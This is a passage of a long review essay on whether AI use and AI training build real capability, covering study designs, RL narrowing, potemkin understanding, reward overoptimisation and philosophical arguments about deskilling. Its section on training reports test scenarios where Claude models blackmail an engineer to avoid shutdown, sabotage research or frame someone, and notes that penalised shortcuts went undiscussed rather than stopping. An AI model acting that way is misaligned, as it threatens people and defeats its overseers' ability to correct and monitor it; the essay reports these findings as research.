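| What they show | Tasks, styles of use and output ($Y$) | Change in unaided capability ($\Delta K$) |
| What they miss | Whether anyone learned | How most people use AI, and for how long |

Fan compared AI use across 670 American occupations to see who the usage records cover. AI exposure averaged 12 to 13 per cent in occupations that usually require a degree, compared with under 1 per cent in those that need little preparation. This supports the claim that the records mostly cover skilled work, but it doesn't show whether the people in them were using old skills or learning new ones.

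The gap affects what institutions know about AI. A company can easily see that its experienced staff produce more, but it has no comparable measure of whether its trainees are learning. ALEKS and Codeforces are exceptions because they have built-in tests or competitive ratings. Fan found nothing equivalent for the general-purpose assistants that most students use.

Linking existing records of AI use and grades isn't enough to show that AI caused a gap between coursework and exam results. Fan used a public dataset that pairs 181 students' AI conversations with their grades. The students scored much higher on assignments, where they could use AI, than on supervised exams. But exams also differ from assignments in format, timing and stakes, and many students did better on coursework than on exams long before chatbots existed.

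### Measuring what people can do alone

Fan proposes a study that would follow students who use an ordinary assistant for their coursework, and link their conversations, with their consent, to tests designed for the purpose. Each part of the design prevents a different mistake:

| What researchers would collect | The mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| An unaided test before the study | Crediting AI with skill that a student already had |
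| An unaided test weeks after the work | Mistaking a brief gain or a disrupted routine for a lasting change |
| Unfamiliar problems on the same topic | Mistaking memorised answers for understanding |
| Records of who planned, wrote and checked each piece of work | Treating students who copy like students who think and then ask |

Riva and colleagues would also test whether people can spot an error without an AI prompting them. They recommend assessing the person's own ability separately from the joint performance of person and AI, so that a gain in one can't hide a loss in the other.

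Such a study would have to be large. Researchers need roughly $16/d^2$ people in each of two equal groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A difference of 0.4, close to what some of the experiments found, takes about 100 people per group. Fan expects effects in everyday use to look smaller, at 0.1 to 0.2, because students use AI in very different ways and software will sometimes misclassify what they did. Detecting a difference of 0.1 takes about 1,600 people per group, and more if they come from the same few classes, since classmates tend to have similar results. An experiment with a thousand people can therefore miss an effect that would matter across a whole school system.

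Students would still choose how to use the assistant, so Fan adds an experiment that would randomly vary whether the same model gives answers, gives hints or comments on a student's own attempt.

Linking students' private conversations to their test results also creates a risk of surveillance. Under Fan's rules, students could refuse without affecting their grades, researchers rather than teachers would hold the data, and nobody could use the results to make decisions about individuals.

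Supervising everyone is expensive, and Rismanchian and colleagues suggest setting more problems that AI can't easily do, such as those with interactive graphs. They acknowledge that this may not work for long, because AI systems can increasingly read images and operate a browser. Software meant to detect AI-written text is no substitute either, because it is unreliable and, according to Fan, unfair to some groups of students.

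METR's second experiment points to another problem with testing people without AI. If those who rely on it most refuse to work without it, the tests will miss the people most likely to have lost skill. Compulsory exams avoid some of this problem, but most workplaces have no equivalent.

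## When a trained model shows the behaviour without the capacity

When developers train an AI model to raise its test scores, those scores can mislead them about what the model can do. A high score may mean that the model has learned the subject, but training can also produce high scores without the model learning it.

### What training on outputs selects for

Developers often use *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* to train models on mathematics and programming. A program checks each response and gives it a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The reward doesn't depend on how the model reached the answer, so any process that produces a correct answer gets the same reward.

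Suppose a developer trains a model on problems such as 5/6 − 1/3, where the larger denominator is always a multiple of the smaller one. The model could learn to find a common denominator or to convert both fractions to the larger denominator. Either method earns full reward on every training problem. But converting to the larger denominator fails on 5/6 − 1/4, because a quarter isn't a whole number of sixths.

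Training may give a model the capacity the developer wanted, or only a narrow substitute that works on problems like those in training. It may also make the model lose an ability it had before. One round of training can have all three effects on different tasks.

A model's values can be just as hard to infer from its training examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how an AI should behave, then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had seen earlier.

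### Training on the test or on the reasons

Anthropic found a narrow substitute for the intended capacity when it tried to correct its models' behaviour in fictional dilemmas. In one dilemma, a model learns that a company plans to shut it down, and the model can blackmail an engineer to prevent this. In others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of extra training for Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22 per cent of cases without extra training.

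| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of good behaviour in situations nearly the same as the test made only a modest difference. Adding the reasons for the behaviour worked much better. But training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit that covers a wider range of situations. Training on advice conversations did better on an older version of that audit, even though in those conversations the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice.

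A released model had a similar problem. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, and its rate of blackmail fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from those in its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not receive that training. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

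The comparison doesn't show how much distance from the test matters by itself, because Anthropic also prepared the advice data more carefully. A Claude model rewrote each answer to fit the company's *constitution*, which sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without this rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent, barely better than with no extra training. The quality of the explanations therefore seems to matter at least as much as the choice of situation.

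Kutasov and colleagues also worried that a model trained on documents about the constitution might learn to recite it without acting on it. In their experiments, models that recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open-ended questions and blackmailed less, which is some evidence against mere recitation. But the models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe, and this gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5.

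Better training data has not solved the general problem. In December, Jack Lindsey, who leads work at Anthropic on what happens inside models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Results from other developers are mixed too. OpenAI reported broad improvements after rewarding a model for traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced OpenAI's main results in one open model, including gains in areas they had left out of training, but the same method had much weaker effects in other models. They suspect that their data wasn't good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve.

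### Correct definitions, wrong examples

A model can also have a narrow substitute for understanding an idea. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) describes GPT-4o correctly explaining an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. Asked to complete a poem in that scheme, GPT-4o supplied a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

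Their explanation starts with why short exams work for people. Let $f$ be someone's interpretation of a concept, which labels each possible example or definition as valid (1) or invalid (0), and let $f^*$ be the correct interpretation. People misunderstand concepts in only a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, for example, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. An examiner can therefore choose a small set of questions $S$, called a *keystone*, that rules out all the usual misunderstandings:

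$$\text{if } f \text{ is a human interpretation and } f(x)=f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S, \text{ then } f=f^*$$

This inference may fail for models because they can misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't. A model has *potemkin understanding* of a concept if it answers every keystone question correctly but still misinterprets the concept elsewhere. The name refers to the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

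Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and treated a correct definition as the keystone. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. For concepts they had defined correctly, they still failed about 40 per cent of the time to produce an example that met given constraints, and about as often to edit an example correctly. They also misjudged whether an example fitted such a concept about 28 per cent of the time, which the paper reports as 0.55 on a scale where 1 is no better than guessing.

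No people took the test, so it doesn't show that people who can define a concept would apply it much better than the models. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, points out that students often memorise definitions they can't use, though its author still expects people to do better than these models. Some of the psychology questions also asked whether posts from a Reddit forum showed a particular bias, which experts could reasonably disagree about.

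The researchers also asked models to judge examples they had produced themselves. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about a third of cases, while o3-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length, did so in under 2 per cent. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, also rarely contradicted itself, but it misapplied concepts roughly as often as the other models.

### How newer models do

The models in that study date from 2024 and early 2025, and current models are much stronger. Several 2026 studies test related gaps between what a model knows and what it does. In a case study of agents playing Minecraft, *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (2026) found that the best models were rapidly getting better at applying knowledge, and that their larger remaining difficulty was working out what they needed to know.

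*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) counted cancer-care cases in which a model's reasoning mentioned the correct next step but its final decision didn't include it. These made up between 3.1 and 9.1 per cent of cases, depending on the model. The model with the lowest rate committed to an action more readily and was often wrong, so its low rate was not a sign of better judgement. A model can mention the correct step among several options without knowing that it is correct, so the figures may overstate how often the models knew what to do.

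Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, found a gap that depended on how the model did the task. They gave models a list of words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter", and had them either judge the words one at a time or list every word that fitted. They scored the answers with F1, which falls if a model leaves out correct words or includes wrong ones. A model that lists six of ten correct words and no wrong ones scores $2 \times 6/(6+10) = 0.75$.

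As open models increased in size, their scores rose from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging and from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing. When the same models wrote a short program to apply the rule, the program scored about 0.99, so they could express the rule almost perfectly even though they failed to carry it out in one pass. When GPT-5.1 could reason before answering, the gap between its judging and listing scores shrank from 0.26 to 0.01, which is indistinguishable from zero.

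Reasoning helped less when models had to write tests for computer code, where no short rule determines what counts as correct. It narrowed the gap for a Claude Opus model from 0.27 to 0.10 but didn't help GPT-5.1. So reasoning eliminates some apparent failures of understanding but not others.

A model can also do well on other tests with little understanding. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, gave five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, thousands of definitions from an international standard and altered versions of them. The models were good at spotting altered definitions, but most also rejected many correct ones. A model that rejected 90 per cent of all definitions at random would get about 90 per cent of the altered ones right but only about 10 per cent of the correct ones. The researchers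 could detect this bias only because they included both kinds.

Some of the rejections may have been reasonable. The standard defines a hyperparameter as a variable that sets the structure of a neural network and how it is trained. An expert might object that other kinds of model have hyperparameters too.

Testing the same rule many times is a stricter way to tell understanding from a lucky shortcut. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) created 1,600 puzzles in which a solver sees three examples of a coloured grid being transformed, works out the rule and applies it to ten new grids. The best open model got 63 per cent of the grids right, but no model got all ten right on more than 24 per cent of the puzzles.

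If a model had an independent 63 per cent chance of solving each grid, it would get all ten right only about 1 per cent of the time. The actual rate was much higher, which suggests that models had found a reliable rule for some puzzles and only a partial one, or none, for others. An average score does not show this difference. These were open models, mostly of moderate size, so the results are a poor guide to the strongest systems.

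### Does reinforcement learning narrow what a model can solve?

Training might also take away abilities that a model already had. Researchers have argued about this since Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. They used two related measures. *Pass@1* is the share of problems a model solves in one attempt, on average. *Pass@k* is the share it solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model has probability $p$ of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is

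$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose that, before training, a model solves problem A in 30 per cent of attempts and problem B in 2 per cent. After training, it solves A in 80 per cent of attempts and never solves B.

| Attempts ($k$) | A before | B before | Average before | A after | B after | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 2% | 16% | 80% | 0% | 40% |
| 10 | 97% | 18% | 58% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
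| 256 | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The trained model does much better on a single attempt, but the original solves more problems when both can try many times. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems involving images. In one training run, the share of problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) steadily fell. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a large model given 128 attempts solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems before training than after.

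This may be partly because reinforcement learning can only strengthen correct answers that the model happens to produce. In that training run, the model tried each problem eight times per round. If it solves a problem in 2 per cent of attempts, all eight will fail about 85 per cent of the time, leaving no success to reward. Training also makes the approaches that work on easier problems more common. The trained model's responses were less varied too, but restoring the original variety narrowed the gap only slightly.

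Yue and colleagues conclude that this training mostly made models more likely to use solutions they could already produce. On a hard competition exam, the original model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. *Distillation*, in which a model learns from a stronger model's worked solutions, did let a model solve problems it could not solve before.

A model with hundreds of attempts can guess some answers, especially when they are small whole numbers. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved. On one set of school mathematics problems, the original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Programming problems are also hard to solve by luck, because the code has to pass a set of tests.

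In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) disputed the measure. They counted an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct, and found that trained models stayed ahead of base models even with many attempts. Another model judged the reasoning, so the result depends on its reliability as a judge.

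Other researchers trained models for longer or on different problems. *ProRL* (Mingjie Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes training a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. On some tasks, the trained model solved problems that the original failed on every attempt. On some mathematics benchmarks where the original was already strong, the range of problems it could solve stayed the same or shrank. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training can also take a model beyond its starting abilities when developers choose and order the problems suitably.

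These results are compatible if narrowing is common under short training on familiar problems but not inevitable. Yue and colleagues themselves suggested that longer training and more interaction with an environment might produce new abilities. Their experiments used models that are far behind today's best, so the results shouldn't be taken as evidence of a limit on what current systems can do.

Whether the narrowing counts as losing a capacity depends on how the model will be used. A model that solves a problem in 2 per cent of attempts is unreliable on that problem, and someone who asks a question once is better off with the trained model. But if a program can check the answers, as with computer-checked proofs, a rare success is valuable because the user can keep trying until an answer passes.

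### Over-optimised rewards and lost calibration

Gao, Schulman and Hilton had earlier found a different kind of loss in language models trained against a reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), they used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. When they optimised a language model against a small reward model, the score it gave kept rising, while the score from the large one rose at first and then fell.

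For best-of-N sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of $N$ responses, they found that the large model's score followed

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)$$

Here $d$ measures how far selection has moved the responses from what the language model would normally write. The constant $\alpha$ reflects the early gain, and $\beta$ reflects how quickly errors in the small model undo it. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the score peaks at $d = 2$, which corresponds to choosing among about 150 responses, and choosing among more lowers the score. Larger reward models, trained on more data, allowed more improvement before the decline.

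In mathematics and programming, developers now often avoid this problem by using programs to check answers, as in the training of Yue and colleagues' models. Increasingly, other AI models write these checks. Chen and colleagues found that sets of code tests written by models accepted only 19 to 42 per cent of correct solutions, often because the tests included requirements that nobody had asked for. When the researchers used a model's answer key as the training reward, the trained model's accuracy was 1.9 percentage points lower than with a complete key, a small loss on a simple task where the model's key was mostly right. Developers also still use preference models where no program can check the answer, as Meta did in training its chat characters.

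Preference training has also affected *calibration*, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are correct. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a set of exam questions before the company trained it to be a helpful assistant, and much less so afterwards.

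The model may not have lost the underlying information. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic largely restored the calibration of a model trained on human preferences by raising its temperature, which spreads probability more evenly across possible answers. Because changing this one setting largely reverses the loss, it is much less serious than forgetting.

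Newer work tests whether a model's probabilities agree with one another. Suppose a model gives rain a 50 per cent chance, and puts the chance of a delayed train at 80 per cent if it rains and 20 per cent if it doesn't. It should then put the overall chance of a delay at

$$0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.5$$

*Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven leading models on this rule and found about a 4.5-fold variation in how well they followed it. A model's answers were more likely to be wrong where it persistently broke the rule. The study compares finished models, so it can't show whether preference training caused the inconsistency.

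### When is behaviour enough evidence?

All these tests infer a capacity from behaviour, which raises the question of when that inference is justified. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, Julia Haas and colleagues (2026) distinguish *moral performance*, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from *moral competence*, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. For example, a model might refuse to blackmail someone because of the harm to the victim, or because the situation resembles training examples that ended in refusal.

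The difference affects what the model will do in new cases. Researchers can test for it by changing details that should make no moral difference and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Kutasov and colleagues did something like this when they changed the AI's name in one of their scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research significantly more often under other names than under the name Claude. An AI's name has no bearing on whether sabotage is wrong, so this is evidence against moral competence in that situation. A good test would also change details that do matter, such as whether the victim consented, and check that the behaviour changes appropriately.

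No finite set of tests can prove competence. Ned Block made this point in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) by imagining a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation of a fixed length. It would talk like an intelligent person but only look up its answers. But such a machine would need an impossible amount of storage. A real model that handles a huge variety of new cases can't have stored an answer to each, so it must be using some more general method. Success on more varied cases rules out more of the narrow methods that could stand in for the capacity being tested.

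We have no direct access to other people's understanding either. Alan Turing replied similarly to sceptics about machine thought in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), noting that people usually assume others think. It seems arbitrary to accept broad and varied behaviour as sufficient evidence of understanding in people but reject it for machines.

This is a strong reply, but it doesn't justify giving a model the same short exam as a person and drawing the same conclusion. Mancoridis and colleagues' argument implies that a model needs a broader test until researchers know as much about its typical errors as they do about people's. The broader test would require more evidence of the same kind, not proof of some inner quality that people never have to demonstrate.

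Researchers can test whether a model reliably solves new problems without settling what to call the process. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) argues that standard definitions of reasoning don't fit the computations that language models perform. That may be a good reason to choose a different word.

Moral competence depends by definition on the process behind a model's answers. Reading the model's written reasoning may not reveal that process, because the reasoning is also an output that training can change. Google reported in October 2026 that penalising shortcuts the model openly discussed reduced the discussion, but this did not show that the model took fewer shortcuts. Lindsey adds that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, and so wants better methods for inspecting their internal activity.

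Mondorf and colleagues found that the models' internal representations of their grid puzzles were similar when the puzzles involved the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, even if their rules were otherwise quite different. The models grouped puzzles less by the broader concepts the benchmark was designed to test, such as "inside and outside". This suggests that the models had learned general ideas, though not the ones a reader would infer from the benchmark's labels.

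## Whether losing an unaided skill is a harm

A developer who finds that training has removed an ability from a model can go back to an earlier copy, but a person who loses a skill has to relearn it. She may no longer want it, since people have given up many skills without regret. Philosophers disagree about when such a loss harms anyone.

Three cases help test their answers. A sailor who uses satellite navigation forgets how to find her position from the stars. A radiologist whose software reads scans gets worse at reading them herself. Someone who asks an assistant what to say whenever a friend is in trouble gets worse at working it out alone. Suppose in each case the results with the tool are usually at least as good as before.

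### Is the tool part of the person?

Perhaps these people have lost nothing, and a test without the tool leaves out part of what they think with. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that a process outside the head is part of a person's thinking if we would call it thinking had it happened inside. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players often turn a shape on the screen to find out whether it fits. Turning it this way takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while turning it in the imagination takes about 1,000.

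Clark and Chalmers's main example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. He wants to visit a museum, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, who has a normal memory, recalls the address and walks there too. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that we should say the same of Otto before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

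If they are right, testing the sailor without her satellite receiver is like testing Inga with part of her memory removed. The score would be accurate, but it would cover only part of the system that normally navigates.

Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook as part of his mind because he always has it with him, can easily find what he needs in it, and automatically trusts what he reads there. He also wrote the information down himself, but they were less sure that this is necessary. They thought the internet would usually fail several of these conditions.

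Clark has since applied the idea to generative AI. According to *Doom Researching* (2026), he argued in 2025 that AI systems can in principle be part of a person's thinking, and called for "extended cognitive hygiene", habits that keep people's own thinking from degrading when they delegate some of it. Frankel (2025), in *AI may blunt our thinking skills*, reports that Clark regards extending the mind as neither good nor bad in itself, and that he advises people to think about a subject before asking an AI about it and to treat the AI as a colleague who sometimes has great ideas and is sometimes badly wrong.

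This advice is sensible but hard to reconcile with the original argument, because Otto doesn't treat his notebook as an unreliable colleague. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that automatic trust is the main way teams of people and AI go wrong, so a well-used language model is "consulted, not extended". Someone who accepts every answer comes closer to meeting Clark and Chalmers's conditions than someone who checks, but uses the assistant less well.

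Tools can also fail. Clark and Chalmers reply that brains do too, since Inga can't use her memory when she is asleep or very drunk, and that what matters is whether the resource is generally there when she needs it. This answers the worry about an occasional flat battery, but an outage can take the same ability from everyone who uses a service at once, whereas other people are awake when Inga sleeps. Clark himself worries about power cuts and cyberattacks. The sailor has an obvious reason to keep a backup, though a second receiver might work as well as navigating by the stars.

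A more serious problem is that someone else may control the tool. Autonomy's *The ethics of extension* points out that people extend their minds into phones that companies own, monitor and partly manipulate. In an experiment that Frankel describes, volunteers typed a list of words to help them remember it, and the researchers secretly added another word. The volunteers were highly confident that the extra word had been on the original list.

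In *Hostile Scaffolding*, Timms and Spurrett call external aids "hostile" when they change the mental demands of a task in ways that harm the user and benefit someone else. Their main example is the electronic gambling machine. A badly designed calendar isn't hostile in this sense, because nobody gains from its faults. They note that the philosopher Kim Sterelny doubted that such exploitation would be a serious problem, partly because tools that many people share tend to be reliable. That seems right for maps and public signs, but it is less reassuring for an assistant that writes a different answer for each user, since other people can't easily notice what is wrong with each answer.

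If a tool is part of someone's mind, it matters more who else controls it. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with a person's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that imposed changes that disrupt how someone reasons with an AI system need justification in proportion to the disruption, even if the system only supports her thinking. The extended-mind argument therefore gives the sailor less reason to regret losing her old skill, but more reason to care who runs the satellites.

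### Which skills matter?

Sharma and colleagues, by contrast, count the loss of a skill as disempowering only if the person needs that skill to see the world accurately, to sense their own values or to act on them. The sailor's loss of knowledge of the stars therefore does not count.

The radiologist is a harder case. Reading a scan is a way of seeing accurately, so losing that skill may be a harm. Navigating by the stars is also a way of finding out something true, and a sailor can lose that skill without harm only because she can get the same information from GPS. Similarly, a radiologist who loses her skill still sees accurately if her software is as good as she was and she knows when to doubt it. Whether losing a skill of this kind is a harm depends on how good and how dependable the replacement is.

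An assistant can't replace a person's own values in the same way. Sharma and colleagues hold that each person has to discover her values for herself, so an AI that substitutes its own judgement may disempower her even if it is meant to help. In some of the conversations they analysed, users had the assistant script their romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, down to the emojis and how many hours to wait before sending. The users apparently sent these texts with few changes and returned immediately for the next one. The messages may not have expressed what the sender thought or wanted, and more charming scripts wouldn't have fixed that. Someone who knows what she wants to tell a friend and asks for help with the wording is much less likely to have this problem.

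*The extended hollowed mind* (2025) divides skills by the type of thinking involved. It accepts the comparison between AI and calculators for routine procedures and looking things up, but not for reasoning that brings many considerations together, such as building an argument. People who skip that effort may never learn to reason deeply. Both approaches imply that it is fine for the sailor to forget how to navigate by the stars, but that the friend's case is worrying. They differ over someone who has an AI compare two insurance contracts, because she has delegated a good deal of reasoning but may still end up with accurate beliefs and a policy that suits her.

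Any such division is hard to make because people may not know which skills they will need. For example, a pupil who has never subtracted fractions may not notice that 5/6 − 1/4 can't be 2, even though the procedure seems routine. Sharma and colleagues' test also covers only disempowerment, not every kind of harm. A radiologist who keeps an accurate view of her patients could still lose her job or her pleasure in the work.

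### Doing something and having it done

That pleasure is close to what the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre describes in *The Nature of the Virtues* (1981), an extract from his book *After Virtue*. He imagines teaching chess to a clever seven-year-old who has no wish to learn but loves candy. He offers the child 50 cents' worth of candy for playing once a week and another 50 cents' worth for winning (quoted in the blog post *After Virtue / Alasdair MacIntyre*, 2019). As long as the child plays only for candy, they have every reason to cheat if nobody will notice. MacIntyre hopes that the child will eventually come to value what chess itself offers and cheating can't provide, such as a particular kind of strategic imagination.

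Candy, money, status and power are *external goods*, which people can get in many ways. Strategic imagination of the kind chess develops is an *internal good*, which people can get only by taking part in the activity and trying to meet its standards. MacIntyre's other main example is portrait painting, whose internal goods include excellent portraits and the life of a painter.

He calls activities with such goods "practices". They are complex, cooperative and socially established, and they extend what people can achieve and what they think worth achieving, so doing a task oneself is far from enough to make it a practice. Chess, architecture and farming qualify, but tic-tac-toe, bricklaying and planting turnips don't.

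This kind of loss differs from proxy failure. Suppose a machine starts to paint portraits exactly as good as a painter's, and she lets it take over her commissions. Her customers lose nothing, but she no longer lives as a painter. One could add this loss to the list of unmentioned features in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, but no better way of judging portraits would reveal it. *Missing the point?*, an essay on a University of Edinburgh blog, applies the same reasoning to students who use AI uncritically. They may still get their degrees, but they miss the disciplined inquiry and the judgement that studying is supposed to develop.

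A sailor who loves finding her way by the stars loses something that GPS can't give her, while one who only wants to reach port loses very little. Medicine has internal goods too, but it exists for patients, and a radiologist's satisfaction couldn't justify missing tumours that software would find.

Another of MacIntyre's distinctions is more useful for the case of the friend. He calls a means *internal* to an end when nobody can adequately describe the end without describing the means. Comforting a friend seems to be like this, because the friend partly wants someone to have thought about her. An assistant can supply excellent words without anyone having done so. Frankel describes a similar argument by Zachary Wojtowicz and Simon DeDeo, who point out that people value the effort behind an apology and may doubt its sincerity if they suspect an AI wrote it.

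A defender of delegation can reply that people remain free to do what they love. People still play chess, even though chess programs beat everyone. Nobody has time for every worthwhile activity, and a radiologist who gets home an hour earlier might take up painting. MacIntyre's argument establishes that something of value can disappear while the output stays perfect, but not how much that value should count against the time saved. The argument is strongest when people aren't free to choose, as when an employer sets targets that nobody could meet unaided.

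### When the metric becomes the aim

A person may also stop caring about what she has lost. Nguyen's *Value Capture* (2024) describes two people on a long holiday in Europe who refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps and cancelled dinners because their Fitbits showed they hadn't reached their daily goals.

Nguyen calls this *value capture*. A person whose values are rich and subtle, or still developing, encounters a simplified version of them, often a number, in her surroundings. She adopts that version without adapting it, and it comes to dominate her decisions.

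Following an incentive is different from value capture. When *US News & World Report* began to rank American law schools, administrators had to pursue a higher rank, whatever they personally valued, because donations and student interest depended on it. Many applicants, however, began to care about the rankings for their own sake and stopped asking what they wanted from a legal education. Similarly, an Amazon employee who ran useless AI tasks to climb the leaderboard, and thought this silly, was only responding to an incentive. If she had come to believe that a high position made her a good engineer, that would have been value capture.

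In proxy failure, a person can keep her original goal and object when the measure misleads her. After value capture, she judges success by the measure, so she has nothing to object to. A radiologist who has come to care about scans cleared per hour may know that she is getting worse at reading them and not mind. She may not realise that her values have changed. In what Nguyen calls *application capture*, she would still say that she values careful diagnosis, but she would use the count to judge whether she has had a good week.

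People often choose this, and it often works. They buy Fitbits because they want a push to walk more, and they do walk more. Nguyen accepts that the benefits may sometimes outweigh the drawbacks, and does not object to people using metrics they control. For example, someone might count steps for a few months, ask whether she feels healthier, and change the target if she doesn't. Nguyen also does not think people have to invent their own values, since most people get them from parents, teachers and friends and then adapt them.

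Value capture can still be hard to tell from a change of mind. A radiologist might decide, after careful thought, that seeing more patients matters more than keeping her skill at reading scans, and she might be right.

### Skills that responsibility requires

Other people may depend on a skill that its owner is happy to lose. In *Artificial Intelligence Decision Making and Moral Deskilling*, Green defines moral deskilling as losing skill at making moral decisions through lack of experience and practice, and credits the idea to the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who developed it in 2015. Vallor starts from the machinists and artisans whose craft knowledge lost its economic value when factories automated. She worries that technologies such as automated weapons and social robots could weaken moral skills too. She thinks this would be especially serious because people need moral skills to develop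 practical wisdom and good character.

The third case therefore matters beyond one friendship. Someone who works out whether a friend wants advice or just company, and sometimes guesses wrong, is practising for harder decisions. If an assistant always makes that judgement for her, she may be less prepared when she has to choose a parent's medical care.

Vallor also sees ways for technology to build moral skill, though she argued that market and cultural forces weren't yet pushing in that direction. An assistant might tell someone that their message sounds colder than they intended, and they might remember this next time. People have always asked for advice, and some are no wiser after years of making decisions unaided. It also isn't clear that moral judgement fades with disuse as first aid and manual flying skills do. The risk is real, but the argument needs the kind of evidence that researchers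 have gathered for other skills.

The radiologist's responsibility is easier to specify. If she signs the report, she must be able to recognise when the software is wrong. Bainbridge makes a similar point about operators who have to take over from a machine. If the software misreads 50 scans in every 1,000, a radiologist who catches 80 per cent of its errors leaves 10 in the reports. If her skill fades and she catches only 20 per cent, she leaves 40, and her signature still suggests that a competent person has checked every report.

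But better software could make up for a worse checker. If the software misread only 10 scans in 1,000, and its errors were no harder to spot, the less skilled radiologist would leave 8 errors, fewer than she left with the old software when she was skilled. The skilled radiologist would leave 2, so her skill would still help, but perhaps not enough to justify the years it takes to acquire and maintain. Checking also doesn't always require the ability to do the work. A hospital can compare the software's readings with later biopsies, and a computer can check a proof it could not have found.

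These replies don't refute the narrower claim that somebody has to be able to investigate when the software and the biopsy disagree, even if not every radiologist needs to. And if a hospital lets its doctors lose the skill, it shouldn't hold them responsible for errors they can no longer see.

### People who never had the skill

Some people have little unaided skill to lose, unlike those in the cases so far. Otto can't get his memory back, and without the notebook he wouldn't reach the museum. The psychologist Lauren Richmond told Frankel that delegating mental work to tools may benefit people whose own abilities are declining. A clinic with no radiologist gains from software that reads scans fairly well, and someone who struggles to put feelings into words might send her friend nothing without a tool's help. In Aysa Fan's notation, $Y$ rises for these people while $\Delta K$ stays at about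 zero. Taking the tools away to protect other people's skills would leave this group worse off.

Delegation also frees time for people who do have the skill, though they don't always get to keep that time. A radiologist who finishes early may go home, or her hospital may give her more scans.

The argument from access is much weaker for people who would otherwise have learned the skill. A medical student who can't yet read a scan gets better results with the software, as does the clinic without a radiologist, but the student would have become a radiologist, and delegation could keep her from acquiring the skill. That matters to the clinic too, because it relies on radiologists elsewhere to find out whether its software works, and the next generation of radiologists will come from today's students.

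## What can be optimised instead

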